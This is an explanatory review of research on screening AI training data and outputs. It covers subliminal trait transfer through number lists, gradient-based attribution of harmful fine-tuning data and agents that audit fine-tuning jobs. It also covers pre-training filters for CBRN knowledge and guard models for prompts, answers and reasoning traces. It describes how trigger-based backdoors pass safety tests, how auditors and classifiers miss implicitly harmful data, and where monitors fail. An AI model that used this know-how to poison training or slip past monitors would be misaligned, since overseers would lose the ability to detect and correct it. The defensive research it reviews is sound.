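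For each animal, Nief and colleagues generated 10,000 lists of numbers and asked the student 50 questions, 100 times each. Qwen mentioned wolves in 8.9% of its answers before training. After training on numbers from a teacher model that favored wolves, the share was 20.8% at rank 8, 50.4% at rank 32 and 10.3% at rank 512. The effect disappeared when they trained all the parameters, and it did not appear in Llama 3.1.

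The system prompt, a hidden instruction placed before the conversation, mattered even more. In one run at rank 8, the system prompt used in training identified Qwen as ChatGPT. The student mentioned wolves in 97.9% of answers under that prompt but in 0.9% under Qwen's usual prompt. A tester who used only the usual prompt would have concluded that the training had no effect.

Nief and colleagues call the effect a fragile artefact of the training settings. That makes it an unreliable way to attack a model, and an attacker would probably also need a harmful teacher closely related to the student. Egler and colleagues consider it a less likely threat to fine-tuning services for this reason. But LoRA is widely used, and OpenAI doesn't disclose how its fine-tuning service trains models, so outsiders can't tell how much the results on open models apply to it. A liking for wolves is harmless in itself,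 but Egler and colleagues also produced a harmful model using a misaligned teacher, and it was the hardest of their eight for the auditing agents to detect.

Earlier work by Schrodi and colleagues (2025) helps explain why a text classifier cannot detect the signal. They found that the trait passes through the particular numbers on which the teacher and student would have made different predictions. Leaving those numbers out of the student's training removed the effect. Nothing in the text distinguishes these numbers from the others, so finding them requires running both models. Since the same file can change one model and leave another unaffected, no label based on the text alone could be correct for every model.

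### Tracing harmful behaviour to the data

GradShield belongs to a wider family of methods called data attribution, which estimate how much each training example contributed to a model's behaviour. Pan and colleagues start from a few examples already known to be harmful and look for others that would change the model in a similar way. Their influence score is

influence(x) = η × cos(∇L(target), ∇L(x))

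where η is the average learning rate, the size of the training steps, and "target" is the set of known harmful examples. The cosine is close to 1 when two gradients point the same way and close to 0 when they are unrelated. To save computation, the method compresses each gradient to 8,192 numbers.

In one of their tests, 97 harmful examples were scattered among about 41,700 harmless ones (roughly 0.23% of the total). Tracing long harmful answers back to the training data worked poorly because most words in such answers are ordinary and obscure the signal from the harmful parts. The team instead used Llama Guard to find fewer than 200 suspicious examples, had people check them, and used the confirmed ones as the target for tracing. On the harmful conversations, their method outperformed existing detectors by up to 7.5% on a measure that combines precision and detection rate across all thresholds.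 For data that taught gender bias, the improvement reached 44.1%.

Gender bias is the better argument for attribution because general safety classifiers may have no category for it. On the conversations, the attribution method needed a text classifier to get started, so that result supports using the two together rather than replacing one with the other.

Jiao, Pan and colleagues (2025) compare attribution methods more broadly in *DATE-LM*. To test detection of harmful data, they hid fewer than 100 unsafe examples among 10,000 ordinary conversations. No method was best on every task in the benchmark, and in some applications a language-model classifier matched or beat attribution. The methods also did substantially worse when the harmless data included safe answers to harmful prompts. This problem is realistic because developers often add such answers to make models safer. Two of the benchmark's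 authors also developed Pan and colleagues' method, so the finding doesn't come from a rival group.

Attribution can also require too much computation. *Enhancing Training Data Attribution with Representational Optimization* describes a calculation needed for classical influence functions, the older mathematical form of attribution, as impractical at large scale. *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2025) says that methods based on parameter gradients also often give noisy results. Both papers propose methods that use a model's internal representations of text and need less computation.

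GradShield needs less computation than classical influence functions because it scores a file in about the time of one pass through the data. Hu and colleagues put the extra computation at 25% for a typical job with four passes. But GradShield also trains on the full file before scoring it and trains again after filtering, so a contaminated file takes at least nine passes' worth of computation instead of four. A clean file takes only the normal four, because GradShield skips scoring if the first model meets its safety test.

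That first test is also GradShield's main weakness. Hu and colleagues assume that the test measures safety accurately, and they exclude attacks that use secret codes or triggers. A model that behaves well until someone supplies the trigger would pass the test, so GradShield would never score its training data.

### Testing the tuned model and auditing the whole job

Providers can test the finished model, as Microsoft does, instead of trying to predict its behaviour from the data. But Egler and colleagues show that a standard test can miss harmful models. Many of their harmful models looked fairly safe when tested with plain harmful questions, and gave harmful answers only when the questions were in the form the attack had trained them on.

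Their solution is an auditing agent, a language model that uses a set of tools to examine a fine-tuning job and score its risk from 0 to 10. The agent, based on Claude Sonnet 4, could inspect the training data, query the model before and after fine-tuning, and run safety tests. Some versions could adapt those tests to patterns they found in the data. For each set of tools, the team audited each of the 13 tuned models 20 times, for a total of 160 audits of harmful models and 100 of harmless ones.

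| What the agent could use | Detection with no false positives | Detection at 1% FPR | Detection at 5% FPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard safety test only | 0.6% | 19.4% | 29.4% |
| Questions to both models only | 0.0% | 1.4% | 6.9% |
| Training data only | 18.1% | 23.1% | 43.1% |
| Data and questions | 5.6% | 20.3% | 40.4% |
| Data, questions and adapted safety test | 45.3% | 47.7% | 57.6% |
| The same, plus data summaries and the ability to run code | 6.2% | 56.2% | 60.1% |
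| Ten audits with data and questions, then a final audit | 49.4% | 50.7% | 55.8% |

The best detection rate at a 1% false-positive rate, 56.2%, is much better than the moderation service's performance on these sets, but an attacker would still have a good chance of success. That result also allows one false positive in 100 audits of harmless models. If the provider allowed none, the same agent's detection rate would fall to 6.2%. The true false-positive rate could be as high as about 5% even if the audits were independent, and they covered only five harmless models.

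Two other rows may therefore be more useful to a provider. An agent with the data, questions and an adapted test caught 45.3% of the harmful jobs with no false positives, and the group of ten audits followed by a final one caught 49.4%. The agent that saw only the training data caught 23.1% at a 1% false-positive rate, more than either way of testing the model alone, which complicates the argument against reading text. A capable reader can notice a suspicious pattern across a file even when no single example breaks a rule.

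Some of the false alarms were arguably correct. A model fine-tuned on a language with little training data sometimes answered harmful questions, though not very helpfully, and the code in the educational dataset could help an attacker. Others were mistakes, such as treating a dataset about proteins and disease as false medical information. Egler and colleagues also warn that a strong enough agent can persuade even a harmless model to misbehave, which would make the model look unsafe.

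A basic audit took several minutes and cost about $1, compared with an average of $120 for the fine-tuning. Ten audits and a final review would cost something over $10, which is still modest. An attacker could try to write training data that misleads the agent. Egler and colleagues failed to distract it this way, but they expect a more sophisticated attacker might succeed.

### Text classifiers as a first screen

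Defenders of text classifiers can accept most of this argument and still run one on every file. In Hu and colleagues' test, screening with Llama Guard before training prevented most of the damage from openly harmful examples. Screening is also quick and can show the customer which examples caused a rejection. A high gradient score is harder to explain because the example may contain nothing objectionable.

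A text screen can also remove openly harmful data, so that the more demanding methods are needed only for files that look clean. Uploading such data is probably the simplest attack to attempt. The screen should not be the only check, and a low number of flags should not count as proof that a file is safe. OpenAI may already use more than its public moderation model. An additional check could explain why it rejected the file in which a developer found no flags, but so could a false alarm.

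How much harmful data a text classifier misses in practice depends on what customers upload. The studies above cannot show this, because they used datasets that researchers had assembled, often to be difficult. A provider could estimate it by taking a random sample of customer files, including ones its classifier passed, and training a separate copy of the same model on each with its normal settings. It would need to label each file by how the model's safety changed after training, because labels based on reading the text would count implicitly harmful files as safe.

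The provider would also need to compare each file with plainly harmless files of similar size. Hu and colleagues cite several studies in which ordinary fine-tuning weakened a model's refusals, so a small loss of safety may have little to do with a particular file. The tests should use each file's system prompts and question formats, since the wolf experiment and the trigger attacks show that a standard test can easily miss an effect.

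Even a large sample might contain few harmful files. If one file in 1,000 were harmful, a sample of 10,000 would contain about ten. An auditing agent with a 1% false-positive rate would also flag about 100 harmless files, so most of its flags would be false alarms and people would have to investigate each one. At a 56.2% detection rate, the agent would miss four or five of the ten harmful files. If its verdicts served as the final labels, those misses would make the text classifier look better than it was. Even if reviewers found all ten and the text classifier had missed five, its true miss rate could be anywhere from about 19% to 81%. A precise estimate would need many more files, or a sample weighted towards suspicious accounts and unusual data, with a correction for that weighting.

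## Does accuracy on labelled documents carry over to pre-training data?

A developer can judge a pre-training filter by its score on labelled documents, or by how much a model trained on the filtered data knows. The second test needs a full training run, so developers could save a lot of compute if the first predicted its result. In the few experiments that measured both, filters with higher scores on labelled documents did better on the second test in some cases and worse in others.

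### Anthropic's two rankings

Chen and colleagues set out to remove text about CBRN weapons but had no labelled documents, so they generated some with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The model produced the harmless documents by answering chemistry and biology questions from MMLU, a broad collection of exam questions. A version without refusal training produced the harmful ones by answering questions from WMDP, a public multiple-choice benchmark of knowledge related to weapons of mass destruction.

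They compared several kinds of classifier:

- Claude 3.5 Sonnet, prompted with a written constitution on CBRN content
- a much smaller language model, fine-tuned on labelled examples
- fastText, using pairs of neighbouring words
- a pair of language models, one of them specialised in harmful CBRN text, which flags a document if the specialised model predicts it much better than the ordinary one
- a list of dangerous names, which scores a document by how densely they occur.

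The prompted classifier had an F1 of 0.96, and the fine-tuned one had 0.94. The prompted classifier used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which was too expensive to run on the whole corpus, so the team scanned everything with the small fine-tuned model. They also tried adding the prompted classifier as a second step and, separately, adding the list of names. They trained a model on each filtered dataset and compared it with one trained on unfiltered data. To keep the datasets the same size, they topped up the filtered ones with examples from a larger pool.

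Chen and colleagues chose the fine-tuned classifier alone as their filter. At the selected threshold, accuracy on WMDP fell from 33.7% to 30.8%, which they describe as a 33% reduction. That figure is the reduction in the model's advantage over random guessing, which would score 25% on four-option questions. The unfiltered model scored 8.7 points above that level and the filtered one 5.8 points above it, a drop of 2.9 points, or 33% of 8.7. If a model either knows an answer or guesses at random, the two scores correspond to knowing about 12% and 8% of the answers.

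The unfiltered model therefore had little relevant knowledge to begin with, which makes the percentage reduction less certain. Each score has a margin of 0.4 points. If that is a standard error, the true reduction is probably between about 22% and 44%. Filtering at that threshold caused no significant drop on the tests of harmless abilities, although the mathematics results were noisy.

Adding the prompted classifier made the filter worse, even though that classifier had the best score on the labelled documents. The two-step filter did not reduce the model's CBRN performance and raised it slightly. The small increase could be noise from training. Noise is less likely to explain the loss of the whole benefit, since the reduction from the fine-tuned classifier was several times the margin of error.

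Chen and colleagues suggest that real pre-training documents differ too much from the synthetic ones. The same model wrote every test document as an answer to an exam-style question, whereas a web corpus also contains papers, forum posts and pages where only two paragraphs in fifty are dangerous. They also suggest that harm is too nuanced to define in a simple prompt, but that a fine-tuned model can learn the distinction from examples. Both explanations are plausible, but the experiment doesn't distinguish between them. The gap between 0.96 and 0.94 was also too small to be a strong reason to prefer either classifier, even on documents like those in the test.

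The synthetic test ranked the filters wrongly, even though its harmful documents came from WMDP questions and the trained models were also tested on WMDP. That overlap should have made it a better predictor.

The team also read samples of real documents that the classifier had flagged, and found that these matched the CBRN content they wanted to remove. This suggests good precision, but flagged documents alone can't be used to work out how many harmful ones the filter missed.

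### A word list tested on papers

O'Brien and colleagues began with labels from subject specialists. WMDP's developers had collected 24,453 papers related to its biology questions and 66,360 papers on general biology. A language model extracted technical terms from the papers related to the questions, and O'Brien and colleagues kept 6,178 of these terms as a blocklist.

A document with fewer than two listed terms passes without further checks. In the two-stage version of the filter, the rest go to ModernBERT-Large, an encoder that the team fine-tuned on 198,184 labelled documents. The encoder scores long documents in chunks, and the filter removes a document if any of its chunks scores above the threshold.

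Almost all the specialists' labels were for scientific papers, so the encoder might have missed the same knowledge in another form. The team therefore had a language model rewrite papers as lecture transcripts, exams and articles. They also had the large language model Llama 3.3 70B label about 75,000 web documents that the blocklist had flagged. Even with both stages running on all the data, building and applying the filter would have taken less than 1% of the computation used in training.

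The blocklist's scores show that an error rate measured on one collection can be a poor guide to the error rate on another. Its precision in the labelled tests from the first section implies that it flagged about 53% of the harmless papers and other reference texts, and 69% of the harmless texts after the team added web documents. It flagged only 8.42% of all documents in the pre-training data, so its false-positive rate there was at most about 8.4%. Most web pages have nothing to do with virology, and the list rarely flags them.

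The blocklist's 98% detection rate is more doubtful. The blocklist had already flagged every web document in the test, so none of them could count as a miss. The figure is based on papers and rewritten papers, and the blocklist's terms came from the same collection. A hobbyist's forum post might describe the same technique in everyday words and contain none of the 6,178 terms. The labelled test probably overstates the blocklist's false alarms on web text and may understate its misses.

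Models trained with and without filtering provide a separate check. O'Brien and colleagues trained models of both kinds, with 6.9 billion parameters, on 550 billion tokens. For one filtered model, they filtered all the data with only the blocklist. For the other, they used the blocklist in the main training phase and both filtering stages in a final phase of 50 billion tokens, which had more scientific text. The table shows each model's accuracy on WMDP's biology questions.

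| Filter | All questions | Excluding questions that models can guess |
|---|---|---|
| None | 52.8% | 43.2% |
| Blocklist throughout | 39.9% | 34.7% |
| Blocklist, then both stages in the final phase | 41.2% | 33.9% |

The second column matters because the wording of the options often reveals the correct answer. Always choosing the longest option scores 46%, and three language models all answered 405 of the questions correctly from the options alone. With those questions excluded, filtering removed 47% to 51% of the advantage over guessing. The filtered models also did no better than chance when judging each answer without seeing the alternatives.

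The effect looks larger than Anthropic's, but the two aren't directly comparable because O'Brien and colleagues targeted only biology and their unfiltered model had much more knowledge to lose.

In the final phase, ModernBERT cleared nearly half of the documents that the blocklist had flagged, so the filter removed 4.96% of documents instead of 9.36%. The two filtered models scored within about a point of each other. This suggests that the encoder mostly restored documents that added little to the model's knowledge of what WMDP tests. The evidence is mild, because the final phase was only about a tenth of training and the blocklist alone had filtered the rest for both models.

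### Filters for toxic web pages

Other developers filter for broader kinds of harm, where good labels are harder to find. Mendu and colleagues trained a classifier, HarmFormer, to separate harmful web pages from pages that only discuss harm. It has an F1 of 85% on its test set, but another language model labelled that set, so the score measures how well HarmFormer reproduces that model's labels. If the labelling model mislabels a news report about a massacre as harmful, HarmFormer's score rises when it makes the same mistake.

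In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini and colleagues (2025) trained a classifier on 10,000 labelled examples, about a twentieth as many as O'Brien and colleagues used for ModernBERT. A set of that size can cover common kinds of toxic text but may contain few examples of any rare kind. Labels for toxic text are also less settled, and Stranisci and colleagues found that existing filters often disagree about the same web sentence.

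Even a very accurate filter for toxic text might not make a model safer. O'Brien and colleagues report that Maini and colleagues gave models the same safety fine-tuning and found that those trained on filtered data were sometimes easier to attack than those trained on unfiltered data. O'Brien and colleagues tested those models further and found that filtering did not consistently make them more resistant to harmful fine-tuning.

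They suspect that filtering works for knowledge but not for tendencies. Precise facts about a virus come from a small number of documents, and a model that never reads them cannot easily work out those facts. A model doesn't need precise knowledge to be rude or to agree to a harmful request, and it may need some exposure to bad behaviour to learn to avoid it. This explanation fits the results so far but is still a hypothesis. If it is right, the link between a classifier's accuracy and its effect on the trained model will depend on the kind of harm as well as the classifier.

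### Filtering tokens instead of documents

The same classifier score can also mean different things depending on what the filter removes. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) compared filters that remove whole documents with filters that remove individual tokens. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge because their models, of at most 1.8 billion parameters, were too small to show dangerous abilities. The filters were meant to remove medical knowledge and keep related subjects such as biology.

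Rathi and Radford needed a label for every token, so they used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that splits a language model's activations into features with describable meanings. One feature might respond to medical research, for example. They labelled a token as medical if it strongly activated at least two medical features. They then labelled neighbouring tokens as medical on weaker evidence, so that the label could cover all of "insert the catheter" instead of only "catheter". The autoencoder needed too much compute to run on the whole corpus, so they used its labels to train a much smaller classifier, which uses the text on both sides of each token.

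The filter can apply the labels in two ways. With masking, the model still reads the medical tokens but isn't trained to predict them. Removal also replaces each medical token with a placeholder, so the model never sees the original.

On test documents from the web, the document classifier had an F1 of 0.941 and the token classifier 0.894, but the token classifier was the better filter. With token filtering, models lost less of their ability in biology for the same loss of medical ability. After token removal, the largest model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about 1/7,000 of the computation, compared with about 1/30 after document filtering.

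A correct decision about a whole document can still remove or keep the wrong text. The document classifier flagged 18% of documents as medical, but only about half of the tokens in those documents were medical. Medical passages also appear in documents on other subjects, and only about 23% of all documents contained no medical tokens. A document filter must either leave those passages in or discard a lot of non-medical text with them.

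The effect is visible in the trained models' answers to a question about how adults usually get botulism. The unfiltered model's answer was contaminated food. The document-filtered model's answer also mentioned food but confused the cause with other bacteria and toxins. The answer from the model trained with token masking gave bullying, peer pressure and social media as causes.

More accurate classifiers generally made better filters in an experiment by Rathi and Radford. They took six token classifiers with test F1 scores from 0.812 to 0.894, set each to remove exactly 20% of tokens, and trained a series of models on each filtered corpus. This is the best evidence that scores on labelled data can carry over to pre-training data, because the test documents came from the same web collection as the training data, and all six classifiers made the same kind of decision and removed the same amount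 of text. Anthropic's comparison used synthetic test documents, which did not come from the same source as its training data.

### How much labelling errors matter

Rathi and Radford also measured the damage from wrong labels by flipping some of the classifier's decisions at random. The classifier was already wrong about 11% of tokens, judged by the autoencoder's labels. If a is its accuracy and r the share of decisions flipped, the new error rate is

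error rate = 1 − a(1 − r) − r(1 − a)

The last term accounts for wrong decisions that become right when flipped. With a = 0.89 and r = 0.05, the error rate rises from 11% to about 15%. Small increases like this made filtering much less effective, but further errors made less difference when the error rate was already high.

A developer can compensate for a weak classifier by lowering the threshold, so that the filter removes nearly all the medical text along with a lot of harmless text. A large enough model can still learn the harmless subjects from what remains, but it performs worse on all subjects, including those the developer wants to keep. Rathi and Radford tested this on models with up to 521 million parameters, so it is uncertain how well it works for the largest models.

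Random flips also do less damage than many real mistakes. A classifier that misses one medical token in ten at random still removes most of the text on every disease, but one with the same overall error rate that fails to recognise a particular disease could leave everything about it in the corpus. The second kind of error matters much more to a developer worried about one dangerous technique, and an average score doesn't distinguish between the two.

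The quality of the training labels also matters, although perhaps less for tokens than for documents. Rathi and Radford trained a small, weak classifier and used its output as labels for a larger one. The larger classifier outperformed the smaller one at the token level but was consistently worse at the document level. Token classifiers also worked nearly as well when every token had the label of its document or sentence, which is much easier to obtain. A developer might therefore be able to build a useful token filter from rough labels, but nobody has shown this for weapons knowledge.

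### The cost of missed and wrongly flagged documents

Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, tested their document classifier on random documents from the same kind of educational web data that Rathi and Radford used, with a similar definition of medicine. They had a language model label 50,000 documents and held some out for testing. The classifier's best F1 on the held-out documents was 0.78, well below the 0.941 of Rathi and Radford's document classifier.

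Part of the gap may come from the mix of documents rather than the classifier. Rathi and Radford trained on equal amounts of medical and other text. If their test documents were similarly balanced, precision would be much higher than on a random sample. If a tenth of the random documents were medical, the same classifier at the same threshold would have an F1 of about 0.90 on an evenly split test set. The two teams also used different classifiers and labelling models, which could explain some of the rest of the gap.

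Glarou and Jaggi used their classifier for two purposes, each of which needed its own threshold. Like the other teams, they removed medical documents from the training data. They also adjusted the model once every 50 training steps to make it worse at predicting the most clearly medical documents, a method they call suppression.

| Threshold | Medical documents caught | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
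| Highest F1 | 85% | about 72% | 0.78 |
| Used for filtering | 99% | 45% | about 0.62 |
| Used for suppression | 51% | 94% | about 0.66 |

The approximate figures are calculated from the others. Both thresholds the team used were sensible choices, though neither would rank well by F1. If a corpus had 100,000 medical documents, the threshold with the highest F1 would leave 15,000 of them in, while the filtering threshold would leave 1,000. Glarou and Jaggi cite Shilov and colleagues (2025), who found that a model quickly gets better at the unwanted subject when even a few documents pass the filter.

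A document that the classifier misses stays in the ordinary training data and is absent from the set that suppression trains the model against. Suppression can offset the miss only if the effect of training against other medical documents carries over to it. A harmless document that the classifier flags is removed from the training data if its score is moderate. If its score is very high, the model also trains against it, which could damage useful knowledge. Glarou and Jaggi therefore chose high precision for suppression and a high detection rate for filtering. They did not vary the classifier's quality, so they can explain how these errors would do harm but not how much.

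The filter caught 99% of the documents but still left the model with some medical knowledge. Loss is higher when a model predicts a text less well. At about 1 billion parameters, filtering alone raised the loss on correct answers to medical questions by 1.27, compared with 0.44 for biology and 0.03 for general subjects. But on medical papers from PubMed, a database of biomedical research, the loss rose by only 0.21. Fine-tuning on about 100,000 tokens from such papers undid that increase. When suppression was used as well as filtering, it took about 2.1 million tokens.

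Fine-tuning on 100,000 tokens did not necessarily restore the missing knowledge. After a similar amount of fine-tuning, the team's filtered 521-million-parameter model matched the unfiltered one on PubMed text, but its loss on medical answers was 1.54 higher, compared with 1.37 higher before the fine-tuning. The model had probably picked up the style and vocabulary of medical papers without learning many of the facts. The choice of test for the trained model can therefore affect how effective a filter appears as much as the choice of labelled documents can.

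### Dual-use science

Dual-use science is the hardest material to filter. A paper on how a virus spreads between mammals reads much the same whether its methods mainly help vaccine developers or would also help someone build a weapon. O'Brien and colleagues' blocklist includes "bioinformatics", "complement activation" and "inactivated vaccine", which are all common terms in ordinary biology.

These experiments avoid much of the difficulty of deciding which documents are harmful. O'Brien and colleagues used the papers from which WMDP was built as examples of what a filter should detect. WMDP is a benchmark whose questions relate to biological threats but are meant to be harmless. Its developers also collected general biology papers, using keywords to exclude those on the target topics. This made the labels cleaner, but it probably also removed many of the borderline papers that a filter would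 have to judge in a real corpus. O'Brien and colleagues say they did not try to settle where the boundary between acceptable and dangerous knowledge should be.

Drawing that boundary imprecisely makes the trained models worse at neighbouring subjects. Chen and colleagues found that an aggressive CBRN filter reduced performance most in chemistry and biology. Token filtering slightly lowered the biology scores of Rathi and Radford's models but did not affect more distant subjects, and Glarou and Jaggi's filter raised the loss on biology questions far more than on general ones. Tests of general ability can therefore make a filter look almost harmless when most of the damage affects students and researchers in the neighbouring field.

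Some of that loss is unavoidable, because the same fact can serve both legitimate and harmful purposes. A prompt filter can use information about who is asking and what they asked earlier, but a pre-training filter keeps or removes a document for every future user. Rathi and Radford suggest releasing a filtered model to the public and giving trusted users a fully capable one. O'Brien and colleagues note that a company could instead let trusted users connect the filtered model to a database of dual-use knowledge. Their filtered models answered biology questions well when the relevant abstract was in the prompt, which is a weakness if untrusted users can supply the documents themselves.

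Even if experts agree on which texts are dangerous, a classifier that finds those texts may miss others that contribute to the capability. Rathi and Radford point out that their classifier looks for text about medicine, while the aim is to remove whatever makes the model better at medicine. Some of that text may not look medical. Fine-tuning data has a similar problem, described in the previous section, although pre-training text usually has to state a fact to teach it.

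### What a decisive test would need

The most useful evidence would come from experts labelling random samples of a real corpus, including documents that the filter passed. Glarou and Jaggi's test comes closest, because it used random documents and counted the misses, but a language model supplied the labels. Checked against 300 documents that Glarou and Jaggi labelled by hand, the model had an F1 of 0.89. If a tenth of those documents were medical, the check included only about 30 medical documents, too few to show which kinds the model tends to miss.

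Weapons knowledge is also too rare to study with a random sample, unlike medicine. Suppose one document in 1,000 is dangerous, and a filter removes 95% of the dangerous documents and 5% of the whole corpus. Only about one in 19,000 of the remaining documents would be dangerous. Experts would have to read around 380,000 documents to find 20 that the filter missed, which would take more than six years of full-time work at two minutes per document.

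Researchers could reduce that work by sampling more heavily from documents that are likely to be misses, which might include those just below the threshold, those with one listed term, and those that a different type of classifier flagged. They would then weight each document by the inverse of its chance of selection, so one with a 1 in 100 chance would count as 100 documents. Some of the sample should still come from documents that no tool marks as suspicious, because misses shared by all the tools can only appear there. At least two experts should judge each document independently, and they should record dual-use cases separately instead of labelling them "harmful" or "harmless".

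The researchers would then need to train models to find out which misses matter. They could start with a well-filtered corpus, put back known numbers of dangerous documents, and test whether models trained on it learn specific facts from those documents. Some models should train on dangerous documents spread across many topics, and others on the same number about a single topic. Repeating this at several model sizes would help show how many misses a developer can tolerate, and whether larger models learn more from the few dangerous documents that remain after filtering.

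## Is harm easier to recognise in model outputs than in requests?

A filter on a live service can judge the model's reply to a user, whereas a pre-training filter has to judge a document without knowing how anyone will use it. Seeing the reply helps a great deal if the aim is to stop the model from giving harmful help. It is less clear that replies are easier to label than requests when each text has its own correct label, and the main recent test found requests easier.

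### Judging the exchange and judging the text

*Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation* (2026) covers 41,944 pairs of prompts and answers from seven models. At least 93% of the answers to prompts labelled malicious were safe. Only 8.5% of the prompts drew a harmful answer from at least one model, and 3.5% of those drew one from all seven. The same request can lead to a harmful exchange with one model and a safe one with another, so a classifier that reads only the request cannot predict whether the exchange will be harmful.

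The paper scores classifiers by the area under the precision-recall curve, which is roughly their average precision as the threshold moves from strict to lenient. A perfect classifier scores 1, and random guessing scores about the share of exchanges that are harmful. Guard models fine-tuned on labels for whole exchanges scored 0.05 to 0.51 when given only the prompt and up to 0.885 when also given the answer. A single language model supplied all the labels, including those in the test set. Part of the gap arises because the label depends on the answer, which the prompt-only classifier isn't given.

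A test of recognition in the narrower sense labels the prompt and the answer separately. In *BELLS-O*, more systems passed 90% detection on answers than on prompts, but the answers were deliberately extreme ones written by an uncensored model. In *TRACE*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) used less extreme material, giving 1,993 English and Chinese prompts to two reasoning models and to modified versions of both that rarely refuse. These models write out their reasoning, called a trace, before the final answer. Three large language models labelled each prompt, trace and answer as safe or unsafe by majority vote. The table shows F1 scores for some of the 18 guard models tested, which were given the prompt along with each trace or answer.

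| Guard model | Prompts | Final answers | Reasoning traces |
|---|---|---|---|
| PolyGuard-8B | 91.2% | 84.2% | 82.6% |
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 88.4% | 83.6% | 75.7% |
| YuFeng-XGuard-8B | 88.3% | 86.1% | 84.3% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 87.0% | 81.4% | 79.6% |
| WildGuard | 86.4% | 69.9% | 59.6% |
| Llama Guard 4 | 66.5% | 62.9% | 50.7% |
| Average of all 18 | 75.8% | 70.5% | 66.3% |

Sixteen of the 18 classifiers did best on prompts. This is partly because 57% of the prompts were unsafe, compared with 45% of the final answers, and F1 rises with the share of harmful texts. YuFeng-XGuard-8B missed 10.6% of the unsafe answers and flagged 14.8% of the safe ones. If it had the same error rates but 57% of the answers were unsafe, its F1 on answers would be about 89%, slightly above its score on prompts. WildGuard's drop of 16.5 points is much too large to be explained by the different shares of unsafe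 texts.

The prompts may also have been unusually easy to classify. The unsafe ones came from a safety benchmark, and many had been reworked with attack techniques. The safe ones came from real conversations with ChatGPT, so a guard model could separate many of the prompts by style. Style was less of a clue to whether an answer was safe, because the same four models wrote all the answers. *TRACE* is therefore good evidence that answers are not generally easier than prompts for current guard models to classify, but weaker evidence that they are harder.

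The low scores on reasoning traces are easier to believe, because guard models are mostly trained on prompts and final answers. A trace can also run to thousands of tokens and describe a harmful method before the model refuses. In one of the paper's examples, a trace lists ways to get a prohibited item through airport security, but the final answer is safe. Whether such a trace does damage depends on whether the user can read it. An operator who hides traces might care only about the answer, while one who displays them needs a classifier trained on traces.

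Three families of guard models in the test explain their verdicts. Wu and colleagues compared these explanations with the passages that the labelling models had quoted as evidence. Even the best explanations overlapped little with those passages, scoring about 15% on traces. A low score does not prove that a guard model flagged the wrong passage, because a model that explained its verdict in its own words would also score badly.

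### Why an answer needs its prompt

Suppose a chatbot writes, "Yes, push it right to the back. Hardly anyone looks there, and the battery should last three months." The answer is harmless if the user asked about leaving a temperature logger in the office fridge, or about hiding a GPS tracker in their own car in case of theft. If the user asked how to hide the tracker in a former partner's car, the chatbot has helped a stalker. A classifier given only the answer has to label all three cases the same way.

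In this example the prompt alone would reveal the stalker's purpose, but not whether the chatbot helped or refused. An exchange classifier reads both the prompt and the answer. The exchange classifiers that Cunningham and colleagues describe at Anthropic assess the prompt first, then check the answer in batches of tokens as the model writes it. The system stores its computation for the prompt to avoid reprocessing it for every batch. The team found that its ordinary prompt classifier could classify exchanges without special training.

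The table compares three systems built on exchange classifiers with an older Anthropic system, in which one classifier checked prompts and a smaller one checked answers in isolation. All four systems screen for help with CBRN weapons. A "serious failure" is a method a paid tester found for getting detailed harmful answers to more than five of eight test questions.

| System | Compute compared with the older system | Serious failures per million test queries | Live traffic refused |
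|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and answer classifiers | 100% | 18.7 | 0.073% |
| One exchange classifier | 150% | 8.9 | 0.038% |
| Small exchange classifier, then a larger one | 27.8% | 8.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then an exchange classifier | 3.5% | 5.1 | 0.050% |

The savings in compute are large and easy to measure. The evidence on missed harm is weaker, because the failure rates come from only 13, 2, 5 and 1 failures. If the older system and the single exchange classifier were equally good, the exchange classifier would still do at least this much better by chance about one time in four. The team also changed the questions and the testers' rewards between rounds. However, the exchange classifier refused about half as much live traffic as the older system, so its lower failure rate did not come from refusing more.

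The team generally set each classifier's threshold so that it would refuse 0.1% of the conversations in WildChat, a public collection of real ChatGPT conversations. This kept a classifier from looking better simply because it flagged more. In the two-stage system, the 0.1% applied only to the larger classifier. The smaller one had a looser threshold that flagged the vast majority of known harmful attempts.

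The refusal rates on live traffic include correct refusals, so they are not false-positive rates. Anthropic measured the final system's 0.05% refusal rate over a month of Claude Sonnet 4.5's traffic, but the paper gives neither precision nor a detection rate for that traffic.

Cunningham and colleagues also compared a probe with separate classifiers on about 7,000 exchanges in which testers sought CBRN help, with every threshold again set to flag 0.1% of WildChat. About 1.4% of attempts produced a harmful answer that the probe never flagged. The probe did better than the smaller classifier and nearly as well as the larger one, but it flagged more harmless science questions.

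Combining the probe with the larger classifier worked substantially better than using either alone or combining the two separate classifiers. This is probably because the probe's errors are more independent of the larger classifier's, as its lower agreement with separate classifiers suggests. The team used the test data to choose the weights for combining scores, which inflates the result, but equal weights did almost as well.

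### Judging an unfinished answer

If a classifier needs the whole answer, the service must either withhold the text until the answer is finished or show it immediately and perhaps retract it. *FreoStream* (2026) defines the alternative, a stream guardrail. After each new token, the guardrail checks the prompt and the answer so far, returns "safe" or "unsafe", and ends the answer at the first "unsafe".

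This rule makes false alarms accumulate. If a classifier wrongly flagged 0.1% of tokens, and its errors were independent, it would stop 39% of harmless 500-token answers, because 1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰ = 0.39. Real errors tend to cluster, so the figure would be lower. Even so, an error rate that would be acceptable for whole texts can be far too high for single tokens.

*From Judgment to Interference* (Li, Sheng and colleagues, 2025) introduces a dataset called FineHarm and a classifier called the Streaming Content Monitor for this task. FineHarm has about 29,000 prompts with answers and a label for every token. The team had a language model mark each sentence of a harmful answer as harmful or not, then labelled the nouns, verbs and adjectives in the harmful sentences as harmful and everything else as harmless. This is crude, since "knife" and "kitchen" get the same label if they appear in the same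 harmful sentence, but two more sophisticated methods gave worse labels when the team checked them.

The monitor learns to label each token and the whole answer at once. A third part of its training rewards consistency, on the principle that a harmful answer must contain at least one harmful token. If h is the probability that the whole answer is harmful and t is the highest probability for any token, then

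consistency = 1 − h + h × t

When h = 0.9 and t = 0.1, consistency is only 0.19, so training pushes the two scores together. When both are 0.9, consistency is 0.91. Learning about whole answers is meant to help the monitor predict how an unfinished one will continue.

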